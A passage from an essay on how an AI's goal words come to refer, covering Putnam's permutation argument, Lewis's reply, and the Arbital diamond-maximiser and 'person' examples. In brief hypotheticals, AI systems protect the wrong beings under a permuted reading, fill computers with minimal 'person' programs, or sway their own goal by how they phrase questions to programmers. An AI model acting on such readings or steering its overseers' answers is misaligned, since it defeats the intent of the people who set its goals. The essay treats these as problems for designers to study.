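"Alice is human" is still true, because "Alice" now refers to Bob, and Bob is one of the things that "human" covers. "The camera is human" is still false, because "the camera" now refers to Alice, whom "human" no longer covers. "The camera watches Alice" is still true, because the new relation holds from Alice to Bob. In general, let I be the ordinary reading and π the permutation. For any name *n* and any general word F,

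$$I(n)\in I(F)\iff\pi(I(n))\in\{\pi(x):x\in I(F)\}$$

This holds because π never maps two things to the same thing. An AI that adopted the permuted reading would agree with every sentence its designers believed, and would then protect Bob and the camera. Adding more sentences wouldn't help, since the permutation reinterprets those too. With three things, there are six such readings, including the ordinary one. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) uses a toy world with five things, which can be rearranged in 120 ways.

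Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, an entry in a database of philosophical research, explains that he meant this result to count against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is whatever anyone thinks. Someone who keeps that view has to find something other than true sentences to tie words to things.

### Lewis's reply

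In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis argues that what a word refers to depends partly on the things themselves. Some groups of things share a nature, and others are arbitrary collections. Silver things make a better group than metal things, metal things make a better group than green things, and all three are far better than a random assortment. Lewis calls the better groups more eligible to be what a word refers to. The best reading of a language balances making people's beliefs true against giving their words eligible referents. Bob and the camera have no shared nature that Alice lacks, so on this view the permuted reading of "human" is not the best one.

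Putnam anticipated the proposal that words refer to natural groups. He argued that the proposal is itself one more sentence, so a permutation can reinterpret "natural" along with every other word. Lewis replied that an interpretation must assign natural groups to words, whether or not it makes that sentence true.

Instructing an AI to read "human" in the natural way just gives it more text to interpret, so the designer has to build the AI to favour natural readings. A simplicity prior might do part of this, because arbitrary groups usually take longer to describe than natural ones. But the length of a description depends on the programming language, and a strange enough language would have a short word for "Bob or the camera".

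Eligibility helps less with names. Suppose two laboratories are exact duplicates, and a permutation swaps everything in one with its counterpart in the other. Every natural group and relation stays the same, but "Alice" now refers to the other Alice. Causal contact can settle this case. Chalmers notes that when he and a distant duplicate of him each think of "Terry", each is thinking of his own colleague. The AI's "Alice" would then refer to the Alice it works with, even if the AI can't tell which laboratory it is in.

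Lewis also accepts that some words have no single referent. In his view, if two candidates fit a word about equally well and nothing fits better, the word refers equally to both. He cites Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity replaced Newton's single quantity with two, rest mass and relativistic mass, and only the second grows with speed. At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no need to distinguish them.

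An AI might have to interpret a pointer that has no single correct referent. Suppose designers who know only Newton's physics tell it to make a one-kilogram weight as massive as possible. Plan A accelerates the weight to 60% of the speed of light, which leaves its rest mass at 1 kilogram and raises its relativistic mass to 1.25 kilograms. Plan B glues on another 100 grams, which raises both masses to about 1.1 kilograms. The AI should choose plan A if "massive" refers to relativistic mass and plan B if it refers to rest mass, but the designers meant neither in particular.

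### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Arbital's discussion of ontology identification, which *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* credits to Yudkowsky, argues that some choices of this kind are about values. In its example, an AI built to maximise diamond learns about neutrons and finds that carbon atoms come in several forms. Carbon-14 has the same six protons as ordinary carbon-12 and forms the same bonds, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier. The AI may know everything about both forms and still not know whether carbon-14 counts toward its goal, because the original goal didn't distinguish them.

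Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows carbon atoms with any number of neutrons. He decided this rather than discovering it about carbon, and Lewis's test doesn't clearly support his decision. Carbon-12 atoms resemble one another more closely than carbon atoms in general do, so they may be the more natural group, although chemists use "carbon" for the wider one.

Facts can still make such a choice matter less. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and an atom of it lasts about 8,000 years on average before it turns into nitrogen. Yudkowsky's maximiser scores how long diamond lasts, so it would gain little from using carbon-14, even though carbon-14 counts as carbon.

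The answer matters more for the word "person". People usually use it as though every mind were either a typical human one or nothing like it. Someone who learns that minds have parts might redefine a person as anything with the right parts. Chimpanzees can plan towards a goal and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language, in which sentences can contain other sentences. They are people if planning and empathy are enough. Requiring recursive language as well would exclude them, but it would also exclude human infants.

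Arbital supposes that we already know the relevant facts about chimpanzee brains. The remaining question is how much to care about chimpanzees, and whoever writes the new definition of "person" answers it, perhaps without noticing. An AI that redefined "person" just to make its model more efficient would also be answering that question.

### Whether the factual part can be separated

Arbital suggests that researchers might separate out a formal part of the problem. They could ask how a goal about carbon should carry over to carbon-12 if no other isotope existed, and separately how an AI should recognise borderline cases and ask about them. Some old goals turn out to have no object. The thesis that credits Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent with the goal of finding someone's sister when that person has no sister. The correct answer there is that the word refers to nothing, and this doesn't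 depend on anyone's values.

The obvious candidate for a factual core is whatever counts under every reasonable definition. For diamond, that means lattices of pure carbon-12. But about 1.1% of the carbon in ordinary diamonds is carbon-13. Under a definition that accepts only carbon-12, an atom counts if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, and the probability of that is 0.989⁵, or about 95%. So a jeweller's diamond, which nobody would call a borderline case, scores about 5% lower under this definition than under one that also accepts carbon-13. This makes little difference as long as every ordinary diamond loses the same share.

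The separation is harder to maintain once an AI starts to optimise, because a powerful AI can make borderline cases common even though they are rare in nature. If "person" means anything with planning and empathy, the person that needs the least computing power may be a small program that barely has either, and an AI maximising the number of people would fill its computers with such programs. Limiting the AI to clear cases prevents this, but it also assigns chimpanzees no value, which answers a question the limit was meant to leave open.

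The AI could instead create only what counts as a person under every definition, and avoid harming anything that counts as a person under any of them. Somebody would still have to decide which definitions are reasonable enough to include, because insects surely count as people under some definition.

### What each answer would mean for a designer

If there is always a fact about what a word refers to, a designer can treat competing readings as hypotheses. The AI could give each one a probability and look for evidence. Its errors would be ordinary mistakes that better learning or philosophy might correct. The designer would still have to make the AI act on the correct reading. That reading might also be unwelcome. Inside a simulation, for example, "whoever ultimately caused my code" would refer to the simulation's creators.

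If there is no correct answer to what a pointer refers to, the AI's probabilities over possible answers don't measure anything. An AI that gives 95% to "any carbon counts" and 5% to "only carbon-12 counts" can't do an experiment to improve those numbers. They are weights in a compromise between two goals, and the designer has to set them deliberately, like the scale on which the AI compared Alice's values with the contractor's.

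If there is no correct answer, asking the programmers would mean having them make a decision, not report one they had already made. Their answer might depend on how the AI phrased the question, which would let the AI influence its own goal. Armstrong and colleagues would tie the goal to what people would have said before the AI was switched on. But programmers who had never heard of isotopes may have had no answer to give.

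If words have a definite referent in some cases but not in others, the AI has to distinguish unknown facts from decisions that nobody has made. One test is whether complete knowledge of the world would settle the question. It would settle whether the stone in a sealed box is diamond or glass, but not whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. An AI that confused the two kinds of question might study physics indefinitely to find out whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, or let its programmers vote on whether a diamond is still in its vault.
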